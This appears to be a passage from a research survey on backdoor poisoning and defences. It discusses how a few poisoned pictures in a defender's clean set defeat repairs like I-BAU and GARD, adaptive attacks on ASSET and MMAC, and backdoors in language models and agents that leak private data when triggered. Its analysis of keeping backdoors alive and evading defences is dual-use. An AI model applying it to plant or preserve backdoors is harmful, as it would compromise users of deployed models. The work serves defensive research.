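| I-BAU | 1,000 | ASR | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 (0.8%) |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | ASR | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 (3%) |
| MW-Net | 100 | Clean accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 (20%) |

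The frequency detector missed almost 97% of the poisoned pictures when its clean set contained one poisoned picture. The detector probably learned from that picture that the traces of the attacker's patch are normal, and every other BadNets picture has the same patch. MNTD probably fails in a similar way. It trains 256 supposedly clean comparison models on the clean set, and if that set includes ten patched digits, some models may learn the backdoor.

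The paper's abstract puts the harmful amount of poison at "less than 1%", but only the I-BAU result fits. The frequency detector and MNTD had exactly 1% poison, Neural Cleanse had 3%, and MW-Net had 20%. Zeng and colleagues report only one level of contamination for each defence, so the table doesn't show how little poison would have been enough. It also doesn't compare the defences at equal levels.

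MW-Net did better than its design would suggest, beating training without a defence by almost 12 percentage points even though its clean set was as noisy as its training data. Random wrong labels pull training in different directions and partly cancel out, while the 80 correct labels pull it in a consistent direction. Backdoor examples that share a trigger and a target class would also pull consistently, so MW-Net might do much worse against them.

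### Why I-BAU is more fragile than Neural Cleanse

Eight poisoned pictures did more damage to I-BAU than thirty did to Neural Cleanse. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to I-BAU's use of fewer corrective pictures, which are clean pictures with a made-up trigger added and the correct label kept. In a hypothetical case, 200 corrective pictures would outnumber eight poisoned ones 25 to 1, but 50 would outnumber them only about 6 to 1.

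A corrective picture also doesn't fully offset a poisoned one, because it contains only an approximation of the real trigger. This may hurt I-BAU more than Neural Cleanse, because I-BAU looks for any pattern that causes errors, whereas Neural Cleanse reconstructs a patch for one suspect class. Zeng and colleagues' explanation fits the result, but they did not test it by varying the number of corrective pictures.

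A second experiment used clean sets drawn at random from the poisoned training data and tested five triggers. I-BAU left the ASR between 93% and 99%, compared with 5% to 19% when the clean sets were pure. For one trigger, the ASR was slightly higher after the repair than before it. Neural Cleanse again did better than I-BAU, with ASRs of 59% to 71%, compared with 16% to 19% for pure sets. MNTD's AUC fell to between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing.

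The frequency detector's results are harder to interpret. With about five poisoned pictures in its clean set of 100, it found 44.88% of the BadNets poison, far more than the 3.11% it found with one. The results with a pure set also differed, at 89.27% and 99.95%, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way. Poisoned pictures in the clean set clearly reduce detection, but 3.11% is a single measurement, and other single poisoned pictures may do less harm. Neural Cleanse's ASR for BadNets is 62.67% in both experiments, which suggests that the same run was reported twice.

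### GARD and a single poisoned picture

In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found even greater sensitivity in a new repair method for CLIP models. A CLIP model converts pictures and captions into vectors (lists of numbers) and is trained so that a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector. To classify a picture, a user compares its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a mushroom" and picks the closest. A backdoor moves the vector of any picture containing the trigger towards the vector of the target class's caption.

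GARD looks for changes to a clean picture that move its vector as far as possible, then trains the model to resist them. For each clean picture x, it searches for

the change δ that maximises 1 − sim(f(x + δ), f(x))

where f(x) is the picture's vector and sim is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. GARD does this once with a faint change to the whole picture, limited to 8/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and once with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the centre. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

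(mismatch between pictures and captions) + 0.8 × (shift from the faint change) + 0.8 × (shift from the patch)

The method measures both shifts from the vector of the unaltered picture, which it holds fixed. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class, because a backdoor makes the model unusually easy to push in the attacker's direction. Wang and colleagues checked this on BadCLIP, an attack with a small patch in the bottom-right corner and "mushroom" as its target class. GARD's patch was larger and in a different place, but it raised the average probability of "mushroom" more than that of any other ImageNet class.

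With a clean set of 20,000 ImageNet pictures, 20 from each class, GARD reduced the ASR below 1% for all six attacks tested on two kinds of CLIP model. Wang and colleagues then added triggered pictures from other classes to the clean set, labelled as mushrooms, and repeated the BadCLIP repair:

| Poisoned pictures added to 20,000 | Poisoned share of the "mushroom" class | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
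| 0 | 0% | 0.82% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 19.03% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 68.68% |
| 5 | 20% | 83.08% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 87.28% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.80% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 99.95% |

One picture is 0.005% of this clean set but 4.8% of the target class, because only 21 pictures are labelled "mushroom". The share within the class may be the better guide to the danger, as it is when an attacker poisons a training set. The defender would not detect the attack from clean accuracy, which started at 61.01% and never fell by more than 0.9 points.

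Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relearns the backdoor from the poisoned pictures during the repair. GARD's formula shows how this could happen. The first term trains the model to match a triggered picture with the mushroom caption. The other two terms use the picture's vector as their reference, and in a backdoored model that vector already lies close to "mushroom". GARD also goes through the clean set ten times, so a single poisoned picture affects ten updates. This repetition may matter, because Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack's success depends on the number of updates on poisoned data as well as the number of poisoned examples. They found that language models needed more poisoned examples to reach a given ASR when each training batch contained a higher proportion of them.

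The test covers one attack on one model, with one result for each number of poisoned pictures. With a single poisoned picture, the ASR was 19%, but a different picture might have produced a much higher or lower figure. The ASR rises steadily to nearly 100% as more poisoned pictures are added, so the general pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew GARD's full procedure and controlled the training, but did not alter the clean set. One attacker repeatedly simulated the repair during training and adjusted the backdoor to survive it. The other trained the model to hide the shifts that GARD checks for. After the real repair, the ASR was at most 0.76% in all four tests. Two poisoned pictures in the clean set were therefore far more effective at preserving the backdoor than either of these attacks.

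The defence works without any clean pictures from the target class. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 mushroom pictures from the pure clean set, the ASR after repair was 0.03%. A defender who knew the target class could therefore remove all the dirty-label poison by discarding every picture with that label, but GARD is meant for defenders who don't know the target class.

Wang and colleagues argue that a carefully verified clean set is practical for GARD because GARD needs relatively little data, whereas some rival methods use 500,000 pictures. Even so, the defender would have to check 20,000 pictures and miss none of the poisoned ones. A smaller set would be easier to check but would weaken the repair. With 1,000 pictures, the ASR after repair was 14.62% for BadCLIP and 87.59% for BadVision, an attack whose trigger is a faint change to the whole picture.

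### Defences that held up

Some defences have worked with data taken from a poisoned source. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set and gave the remainder to four defences as their clean set. The filter drops a picture if an independent CLIP model gives its label a low probability, or if the suspect model fits it unusually well early in training. It keeps about 70% of the pictures. The four defences were Fine-Pruning; I-BAU; Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which deletes the neurons most sensitive to triggers; and Mode Connectivity Repair (MCR), which uses clean data to move the model's weights towards those of a clean model.

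The table gives the average ASR over 11 attacks:

| Defence | 5% of the data, truly clean | Filtered from 10% of the poisoned data | Filtered from all the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 34.2% | 37.4% | 31.0% |
| ANP | 11.2% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| I-BAU | 19.6% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| MCR | 56.2% | 59.3% | 10.9% |

The last column partly reflects the size of the clean set, which was about 35,000 pictures instead of 2,500. The middle column, with roughly 3,500 pictures, is a fairer comparison, and there the filtered data did about as well as truly clean data. But Xu and colleagues do not report how many poisoned pictures passed the filter, so the defences may have tolerated some poison, or the filter may have let almost none through.

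I-BAU's results for individual attacks also changed a lot, even though its average stayed steady. With data filtered from the whole training set, its ASR fell from 91.6% to 13.1% for one attack but rose from 12.8% to 86.4% for GCB, which changes labels but not the training images. Some of GCB's poisoned examples may have passed the filter, which would fit I-BAU's fragility in the traffic-sign experiments.

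A related test gives more direct evidence that a defence can survive missed poison. Xu and colleagues' own repair method retrains the model on the filtered pictures and makes it unlearn the pictures that the filter flagged as poisoned. They tested it against an attacker who knew the method and deliberately used faint or incomplete triggers. Many of the poisoned pictures escaped the filter, yet the ASR after repair was at most 2.4%. The pictures that escaped carried only weak traces of the trigger, and the filter caught most of those with strong traces, which gave the model plenty of examples to unlearn. The harm therefore depends on the strength of the missed triggers as well as their number.

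Clean examples mixed into the suspicious set seem to do less damage than poisoned examples in the clean set. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) presents a method that corrects triggered inputs while the model is in use, using a detector to flag suspicious inputs. When 10% of the flagged inputs were actually clean, the method's accuracy on triggered inputs fell by 1.22 points on average, and when 20% were clean, by 4.25 points.

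The method uses averages of the model's internal responses, which may explain this tolerance. Suppose it calculates the direction from the average clean response, c, to the average triggered response, t. If 10% of the flagged inputs are clean, the calculation gives

(0.9t + 0.1c) − c = 0.9 × (t − c)

This has the right direction and 90% of the right length. If the triggered examples were in the clean set instead, the calculation would be t − (0.9c + 0.1t) = 0.9(t − c), which is the same answer. A defence that averages over its clean set should therefore weaken gradually as poisoned examples are added. GARD and I-BAU lack this protection because they train on each example and can learn the backdoor from a few poisoned ones.

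### The chance of drawing poison at random

A defender who takes a clean set from an untrusted source may include poison by accident. If a share p of the source is poisoned, each random draw is clean with probability 1 − p. For n draws from a large source,

chance of at least one poisoned example = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Poisoning rate of the source | 100 drawn | 1,000 drawn | 20,000 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
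| 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 86.5% |

A poisoning rate of 5% is common in research on backdoors, and at that rate even a set of 100 examples will almost certainly contain poison. A rate of 0.05% is also realistic, since Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label attack, Narcissus, that succeeded after poisoning only that share of a reduced version of ImageNet.

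One poisoned example won't necessarily break a defence, however. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a clean set of 1,000 will contain about 50 poisoned examples, well above the eight that disabled I-BAU and the thirty that weakened Neural Cleanse. At 0.05%, it will contain half an example on average, and the chance of drawing eight or more is about one in 16 million. An attack at the lower rate would therefore almost never disable I-BAU by chance, although fewer than eight examples might still weaken it.

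GARD is more exposed because its clean set is larger. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, 20,000 pictures would include about ten poisoned ones, and ten gave an ASR of 87.28%. The BadCLIP attack poisoned 0.3% of its training pairs. If a defender had drawn 20,000 examples from those pairs, about 60 would have been poisoned, and 20 were enough to raise the ASR to 98.80%. A larger clean set normally makes a repair more reliable, but it also includes more poisoned examples when its source is poisoned.

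Language models can be backdoored at a poisoning rate so low that a randomly chosen clean set would rarely contain a poisoned example. The 250 documents that implanted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model were 0.00016% of its training text. If those documents were of ordinary length, a random sample of 1,000 documents would have about a 0.16% chance of containing one.

### Poison that an attacker places

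The formula assumes that every example in the source is equally likely to enter the clean set, so it understates the risk when an attacker can influence which examples the defender uses. Suppose a publisher releases 50,000 pictures, including a validation split of 1,000, and poisons eight of the 50,000, a rate of 0.016%. A defender who drew 1,000 pictures at random from the whole release would have about a 15% chance of getting any poisoned pictures, and would almost never get all eight. But if the publisher puts the eight pictures in the validation split, a defender who uses that split gets all of them.

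A publisher who also trains the model gains even more from this, because they can implant the backdoor with data nobody else sees and use the few poisoned pictures in the public files only to keep defenders from removing it.

An attacker who plants pictures on the web has less control over what enters the clean set, but can still benefit if the defender chooses the clean examples badly. Several of the automatic selection methods that Zeng and colleagues tested picked more poisoned examples than random selection would have.

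The contamination tests may also understate how much harm an attacker could do with each poisoned picture. Zeng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used ordinary triggered pictures and did not search for the most damaging ones.

In other situations, the formula overstates the risk. A defender who takes their own photographs of traffic signs has a source with a poisoning rate close to zero, whatever the attacker has done to public datasets. But those photographs may differ from the training data in other ways. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared repair methods using clean data from different kinds of source, and found that the repairs worked much less well when the data did not resemble the original training set. This gives defenders a reason to go back to the source that the attacker may have poisoned. Wei and colleagues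 propose transforming the outside pictures to make them more like the training data, which substantially improved the repairs. However, the suspect model guides this transformation, and the attacker may have trained that model.

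## Does seeing the clean set help an attacker who cannot change it?

In two published tests, attackers had the defender's own clean examples but could not alter them. Both did better than an ordinary attack against at least part of the defence. But both also knew how the defence worked and what kind of network it used, and one trained the model, so the tests don't show how much of their success came from seeing the clean set.

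### ASSET with and without knowledge of the architecture

ASSET screens a training set with a detector that should give poisoned pictures a high loss and clean ones a low loss. Pan and colleagues drew its clean set of 1,000 unlabelled pictures at random from the CIFAR-10 test set. Their white-box attacker has those same pictures, the poisoned training set, the full method and the architecture of every network the defender uses. The attacker trains a copy of the detector and adds noise to each poisoned picture to lower the loss that the copy gives it. The defender then trains a new detector on the altered data, so the noise has to work on a network the attacker has never seen.

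Pan and colleagues tried this with seven attacks. The grey-box column covers an attacker who has the same data but does not know the architectures. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary, no defence | Disguised, no defence | Ordinary, after ASSET | White-box, after ASSET | White-box, after ASSET and unlearning | Grey-box, after ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
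| BadNets (patch) | 96.5 | 93.1 | 2.68 | 58.3 | 3.21 | 6.23 |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 94.9 | 83.7 | 0.44 | 8.41 | 0.46 | 4.35 |
| WaNet (warped picture) | 99.4 | 41.2 | 1.89 | 11.4 | 2.45 | 8.64 |
| ISSBA (new trigger for each picture) | 92.6 | 84.1 | 1.55 | 22.5 | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Label-Consistent (clean-label) | 100 | 95.6 | 1.16 | 20.3 | 0.53 | 8.57 |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 76.7 | 34.2 | 1.14 | 2.35 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
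| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.7 | 25.3 | 9.68 | 5.49 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

BadNets gained the most from the disguise. ASSET found 99.5% of the ordinary BadNets pictures but only 60.6% of the disguised ones. With 2,500 poisoned pictures in the training set, that leaves about 13 ordinary pictures or 985 disguised ones. Elsewhere in the paper, just over 30 leftover pictures were enough for an ASR above 30%, so one might expect 985 to produce an ASR higher than the observed 58.3%. Perhaps the pictures ASSET missed were those in which the noise covered the patch best.

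The noise cut the ASR of three of the other triggers, WaNet, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus, by more than half before any defence was applied, so ASSET only partly explains their low final ASR. This is clearest for Narcissus, which poisons just 25 pictures. ASSET missed about 16 of them when they were disguised and 2 when they were not, yet the final ASR was lower with the disguise because the noise had already removed most of the backdoor's effect.

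A defender can also make the model unlearn the backdoor by training it away from the labels of the pictures that ASSET flags. This brought every white-box ASR below 4%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 89.4% for BadNets and from 93.9% to 71.2% for the Label-Consistent attack. For the Label-Consistent attack, ASSET caught about 207 of the 500 poisoned pictures but also flagged about 18,500 clean ones (37.3%), so nearly 99% of the pictures the model unlearned were clean. The defender had to accept either an ASR of 20% or a loss of about 23 points of accuracy, and either is a partial success for the attacker.

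The grey-box attacker tuned the disguise on a ResNet-18 network, while the defender used a VGG-16. The ASR after ASSET never exceeded 8.64%. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret removes much of the risk. Both attackers had the clean set, so they did not test the effect of keeping it secret.

Seeing the 1,000 pictures was therefore not enough for this attack to succeed. It may still have helped the attacker who also knew the architecture, but there is some reason to doubt that it helped much. The clean set affects the attack only through the copied detector, and a detector trained on another 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures should behave similarly. Pan and colleagues found that ASSET works about equally well with clean sets of different sizes, which suggests that ASSET doesn't depend heavily on particular pictures.

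### MMAC and MMDF when the attacker trains the model

In the MMAC paper, Wang and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker, who fully controls the training data and the training process, knows everything about the defence, and has access to the defender's small clean set. MMAC puts ceilings on a model's activations, and MMDF flags inputs whose margin shrinks when those ceilings apply. The attacker uses the clean set to work out which ceilings the defender will choose, then trains the model so that its activations on triggered pictures stay below them.

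The test used a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. The training set contained 45,000 patched pictures, one copy of every picture outside the target class. That is far more than an attacker who only supplied data could expect to hide. The weight β sets how strongly the training favours staying below the ceilings over fitting the data.

| β | Clean accuracy, no defence | ASR, no defence | ASR, MMAC | ASR, MMDF |
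|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.03% | 100% | 2.48% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 88.68% | 100% | 15.76% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 82.33% | 100% | 39.40% | 5.57% |
| 10 | 77.77% | 100% | 53.08% | 2.28% |

At the lowest weight, the attacker gained almost nothing over ordinary BadNets, which had an average ASR of 2.21% against MMAC. At the highest, the attack succeeded on more than half of the triggered pictures, but the model's accuracy was about 14 points below the 91.63% of an ordinary BadNets model. Wang and colleagues treat such low accuracy as a sign that the attack has failed, and a user who knew what accuracy to expect would reject the model.

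The model trained with β = 1 is harder to dismiss because it is only three points less accurate than an ordinary BadNets model, and its ASR under MMAC is seven times as high. If a user measured its accuracy on 500 clean images, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, so the user could mistake the shortfall for sampling error.

MMDF held the ASR to 5.57% or less throughout. At β = 10, many triggered pictures kept the target label under the ceilings, but their margins still fell far enough for MMDF to flag them. However, the attack targeted the ceilings and only indirectly MMDF's test, and the attacker did not use the clean set to calculate MMDF's cut-off. The results also cover only one trigger and include no measure of spread. MMDF's ASR drops from β = 5 to β = 10, although a stronger evasion effort should have raised it, so chance differences between models probably account for a few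 points.

It is also unclear whether this attacker needed the defender's clean pictures. Anyone who trains a model on CIFAR-10 has tens of thousands of similar pictures and could use them to estimate the ceilings. Those estimates would probably be close to the defender's, because MMAC sets its ceilings to preserve the model's average behaviour on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues did not report a version of the attack that used other pictures.

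### ASD and PGRL

Two defences that need only ten clean images per class have also faced adaptive attacks, but it is doubtful whether either attacker had those images.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, present ASD, which trains a model from scratch on untrusted data. The defender starts by trusting only the ten clean pictures per class and treats the rest as suspect. The model learns from the labels of trusted pictures but ignores those of suspect ones, and the defender keeps revising which pictures to trust. In the early stages, the defender trusts the pictures with the lowest loss. In the last stage, the defender trains a temporary copy of the model on the whole dataset for one pass and trusts the pictures whose loss falls least, because networks learn triggers quickly and so the loss on poisoned pictures falls sharply.

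One adaptive attack used a trigger designed to prevent that sharp fall in loss. Its ASR was 99.8% without a defence and 1.4% with ASD. At full strength, the same attack kept an ASR above 99% against ABL and DBD, two older defences that don't use a clean set. Another attack used a trigger that made poisoned pictures resemble the target class in the network's internal features, and ASD reduced its ASR from 99.9% to 1.5%.

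Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker can access "the entire dataset" and knows the model's architecture. The seeds come from that dataset, so the attacker has presumably seen them, but the paper never says that the attacker knows which 100 of the 50,000 pictures they are. Neither attack uses that information. Both tune the trigger on a model trained beforehand, and Gao and colleagues think the attacks failed because such triggers don't carry over well to the model that ASD trains. Zhu and colleagues, who follow the same threat model when testing their decoy method, describe it as full access to the benign dataset, which again suggests the training data in general. Their own adaptive test, in which the ASR fell from 99.99% to 0%, involved no clean set.

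Other results for ASD suggest that the choice of seeds hardly matters, so an attacker should gain little from knowing them. Gao and colleagues repeated the defence five times with different random seeds against four ordinary attacks. The average ASR was between 1.5% and 2.2%, with a standard deviation below one point. An attack tuned to particular seeds could still behave differently, and ASD seems less reliable with smaller sets. With one seed per class, it failed against two of the four attacks, with ASRs of 99.1% and 99.7%.

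Changing the seeds did much more damage than either adaptive attack. With four poisoned seeds, the ASR reached 99.9% for the Blended attack and 98.9% for a clean-label attack, but stayed at or below 5.4% for BadNets and WaNet. With one to three poisoned seeds, it never rose above 4.1%.

PGRL, the defence in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), uses its clean pictures more directly. The defender averages their features into a prototype for each class, and trusts a training picture only if the nearest prototype matches its label. In a second check, the defender makes the model unlearn pictures whose features lie far from those of the clean ones.

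Exact knowledge of the clean set could matter more here than in ASSET, because each prototype rests on so few pictures. Suppose that a feature varies between pictures of the same class with a standard deviation of σ. The average over n pictures typically misses the true class average by

σ / √n

which is 0.32σ for ten pictures and 0.03σ for 1,000. An attacker with plenty of other pictures can estimate the true class average but will still be wrong about the defender's prototype by around 0.32σ. Seeing the ten pictures would remove that error. The attacker would also need a good copy of the network that computes the features, though, and the defender is still training it.

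In the first version of the paper, Guo and colleagues designed a white-box attack that succeeded against PGRL. They attribute its success to a trigger that works on many different models, which makes it more like an adversarial example, a change to the input that fools even a model with no backdoor. If they are right, cleaning the training data would not have stopped it. They also point out that PGRL is meant to stop black-box attackers, who know nothing about the model or how the defender trains it. In their discussion, they do not say whether the attacker had the 100 clean pictures, and an attacker whose trigger fools models in general may not have needed them.

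### Trigger reconstruction and other defences

Adaptive tests of other defences mostly give the attacker the training data, the method or a model, rather than the defender's clean set.

For trigger reconstruction, *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) comes closest. Its attacker knows the training set, the architecture and the training settings, and uses them to design a faint trigger that works with fewer poisoned pictures. This makes the poison harder to notice, but the attacker does not tune the trigger to the clean pictures a defender would use to reconstruct it. An attacker who can read the clean set could check in advance what Neural Cleanse or a similar method would recover from those pictures.

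*BaDExpert* (2023) describes a detector that checks inputs while a model is in use. It relies on a second model, which keeps the backdoor but has unlearned the normal task. One of the paper's adaptive attacks tunes the trigger to avoid activating that second model. Because the attacker uses a model the defender has already built, the test does not measure how much seeing the clean data alone would help. The MMDF experiment is therefore the closest to a test of read access against defences that check inputs during use.

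The attacker in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) has the whole training set and knows the method fully, but doesn't have the trained network that the defender uses to turn pictures into features. The attacker trains a substitute with the same architecture and tries to make poisoned pictures resemble the target class. The defence still worked, so knowing the data and the architecture is not always enough to defeat a defence, although it was enough to get many BadNets pictures past ASSET. Xu and colleagues make similar assumptions when they test their CLIP-guided defence.

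*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) claims more broadly that an adaptive attack, once developed, works regardless of the dataset. If so, the defender's particular clean examples should hardly matter. But the paper's experiments concern defences that fail even without an adaptive attack, so they don't test this claim. The ASSET results are also a reason for caution, since the same disguise worked far better for some triggers than for others on a single dataset.

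### Separating the clean set from other knowledge

| Test | Attacker has the clean set | Attacker knows the architecture | Attacker trains the model | Highest ASR after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, white-box | Yes | Yes | No | 58.3%, or 3.21% with unlearning |
| ASSET, grey-box | Yes | No | No | 8.64% |
| MMAC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 53.08% |
| MMDF | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5.57% |
| ASD | Not stated | Yes | No | 1.5% |
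| PGRL | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | No figure given, but the attack succeeded |

None of these tests compares two attackers who differ only in whether they have the clean set. The ASSET experiment does vary what the attacker knows, but only about the architecture. Comparing ASSET with ASD would not help either, because the defences, the attacks and the sizes of the clean sets all differ.

The designers of each defence also designed the attacks on it. This makes the failed attacks weaker evidence than the successful ones, because a failure may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness* notes that new defences against both adversarial examples and backdoors have repeatedly been broken by attacks built for them. To their credit, Pan and colleagues and the PGRL paper report attacks that hurt the defences they propose. But a successful attack by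 someone with five kinds of knowledge does not show which of the five was necessary.

A direct comparison would test two attackers against the same defender, with the same method, architectures, training data and computing budget. One would have the defender's exact clean set, and the other would have the same number of clean pictures from the same source, with no overlap. The difference between their success rates would measure how much seeing the clean set helps beyond knowing what such pictures look like. Experimenters would also have to report the ASR without a defence and the clean accuracy, since the attackers in the ASSET and MMAC tests lost some of one or the other in evading the defence.

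The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. MMAC's ASR against ordinary BadNets had a standard deviation of 1.84 points, so a few runs for each attacker would reveal a ten-point difference. Against the chessboard trigger it was 36.49 points, so each attacker would need about 210 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A check that needs less computation would keep the attack fixed and change the defender's clean set. The attacker would tune a model or a poisoned dataset against clean set A, and the defender would then apply the defence once with A and again with fresh sets from the same source. If the attack did equally well against all of them, it would not depend on the exact pictures in A. For MMAC, each fresh set would only require recalculating the ceilings, which took Wang and colleagues about 274 seconds per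 model, so 100 sets would take less than eight hours. A lower ASR with the fresh sets would be harder to interpret, because the drop might exaggerate the value of read access. An attacker who didn't know the clean set would have tuned the attack to work against many possible sets.

Either experiment should include clean sets of several sizes, such as one, ten and 100 pictures per class, because the prototype calculation and the ASD results both suggest that exact knowledge of the set is most likely to help when the set is very small. It would also be worth testing attackers who know the architecture and attackers who don't. In the ASSET test, the attacker's data were of little use without that knowledge, so an experiment that hid the architecture might find no effect even if seeing the clean set helps an attacker who also knows the architecture.

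## What changes when the backdoor arrives in a pretrained model?

Most people now adapt a large model they have downloaded rather than train one from scratch. For pictures, they often download an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and train a small classifier, called a head, on those features. For text, they usually download a language model and fine-tune it on examples of the task.

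A defender who downloads a backdoored model gets the weights but not the poisoned examples, so methods that screen a training set, such as ASSET or SAGE, can't be used. The defender can still repair the model, test inputs or reconstruct the trigger, but most methods for doing so need a clean set. The attacker also had training access and could prepare the model for a particular defence. GARD withstood two attackers of this kind, but in the MMAC test, an attacker who also had the clean set partly succeeded.

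The clean set may also be less useful than it looks, because a defender who needs ordinary photographs or text will probably use public data, and whoever trained the model may have used the same files.

### Clean examples that the model has already learned

Fine-tuning changes a model in proportion to its errors. With the usual classification loss, each example pushes up the score of its correct class by an amount proportional to

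1 − p

where p is the probability that the model already gives to that class. A new picture with p = 0.7 gives a push of 0.3. A picture from the training set may have p = 0.999, which gives a push of 0.001, or 300 times less. Fine-tuning on such pictures barely moves the weights, so it has little chance of disturbing a backdoor.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is 93.65% accurate, so it would misclassify about 159 pictures in a clean set of 2,500 test pictures, and each error would give a strong push. If the network fits its training pictures almost perfectly, as large networks usually do, it would misclassify hardly any in a clean set of 2,500 training pictures.

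Training on new examples solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't change neurons that respond only to the trigger. A higher learning rate makes every weight update larger, which may be why Sha and colleagues needed one to stop a model from responding to its trigger. I-BAU should be less affected when the model has already seen the images, because the pattern it adds to them causes errors the model can learn from.

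Validation pictures that the model saw in training can also distort a defence's measurements. A model tends to be more confident about its training pictures than about new ones, so a confidence threshold set using those pictures may reject too many ordinary inputs. Accuracy on the training pictures may also stay high after pruning has begun to harm performance on new ones.

Studies differ in whether the clean set overlaps with the model's training data. *BackdoorBench* uses images that the model has usually trained on, ASSET takes its clean set from the test images, and MNTD assumes no overlap. If images the model has already seen give a weaker signal, tests that reuse them will make fine-tuning look less effective than it would be with new images.

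In one experiment, *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repaired poisoned encoders by distillation, which means training a new "student" encoder to reproduce the old one's features on clean pictures. The pictures came either from the dataset used to pretrain the encoder or, in equal number, from the dataset for the user's own task. Averaged over the 12 combinations of attack and datasets that allow a comparison, the attack success rate after repair was 11.7% with the pretraining pictures and 10.7% with the task pictures. Average clean accuracy was also nearly the same, at 57.8% and 58.2%.

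Individual results varied much more. The pretraining pictures did better in one case, with an ASR of 10.4% against 32.3%, and worse in another, with 23.2% against 5.0%. The two sets of pictures also differed in subject matter, not just in whether they had been used for pretraining. And the student starts with random weights, so it has not been pretrained on either set. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. A better test would fine-tune copies of one backdoored model on equal numbers of training and held-out pictures from the same dataset.

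### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studied an attacker who put a backdoor into a pretrained language model, with a rare word as the trigger, before the victim fine-tuned it. The attack was possible both when the attacker knew the victim's fine-tuning dataset and when the attacker had only related data from another domain, so keeping the fine-tuning data private is not a reliable protection.

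In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) implanted a backdoor in AI agents, which are language models that browse websites or call software tools. The backdoor made an agent send private information to a remote server when the trigger appeared in something it read. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean examples and measured how often the leak still occurred.

For web browsing, the clean examples came from the poisoned dataset with every poisoned example removed, and the ASR stayed at 100%. For customer service, the model had learned the backdoor on retail tasks, and the clean data consisted of 70 airline examples and between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use. The ASR stayed above 90%. A developer measuring only task performance would have seen the agents initially improve at their ordinary tasks during this training.

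The backdoor survived both reused and new examples. The two experiments can't show which kind works better, because the tasks and the original poisoning rates also differed. Those rates were very high, 25% for web browsing and 50% for customer service, and a weaker backdoor might have faded sooner.

In a further experiment, Boisvert and colleagues took a model with a 5% poisoning rate and trained it by reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. After three passes, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the ASR had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so there were no leaks for the reward to discourage. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent could have leaked data and still earned the reward by completing the task.

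Clean fine-tuning can remove more of a backdoor if the defender accepts a large loss of clean accuracy. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for language models that classify text. On a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, fine-tuning reduced one attack's success rate on Llama3-8B from 100% to 13.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 43.3%.

Boisvert and colleagues also used clean data to calibrate a detector called Watch the Weights. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning has changed a model's weights, then flags inputs whose activations align unusually with those directions. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of ordinary customer-service tasks and all ordinary web tasks, which made it useless in practice. For customer service, the calibration data was a poor reference even though it was clean, because most of it came from the general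 tool-use examples and normal airline requests looked abnormal by comparison.

Even when a repair lowers the ASR, the backdoor may be easy to revive. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that various methods had repaired for five more passes over 1,000 pictures. A few of these pictures carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. There were less than 1% as many of them as there were poisoned pictures in the original attack, so fewer than 25 if that attack used 2,500.

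The backdoor came back quickly. After the extra training, the average ASR was about 82% for models repaired with ANP and 85% for those repaired with FST, a fine-tuning method. Models that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the few poisoned pictures had mostly revived what remained of the original backdoor. The ASR also stayed low when the original repair had used pictures with the real trigger and their correct labels, though a defender would rarely have those.

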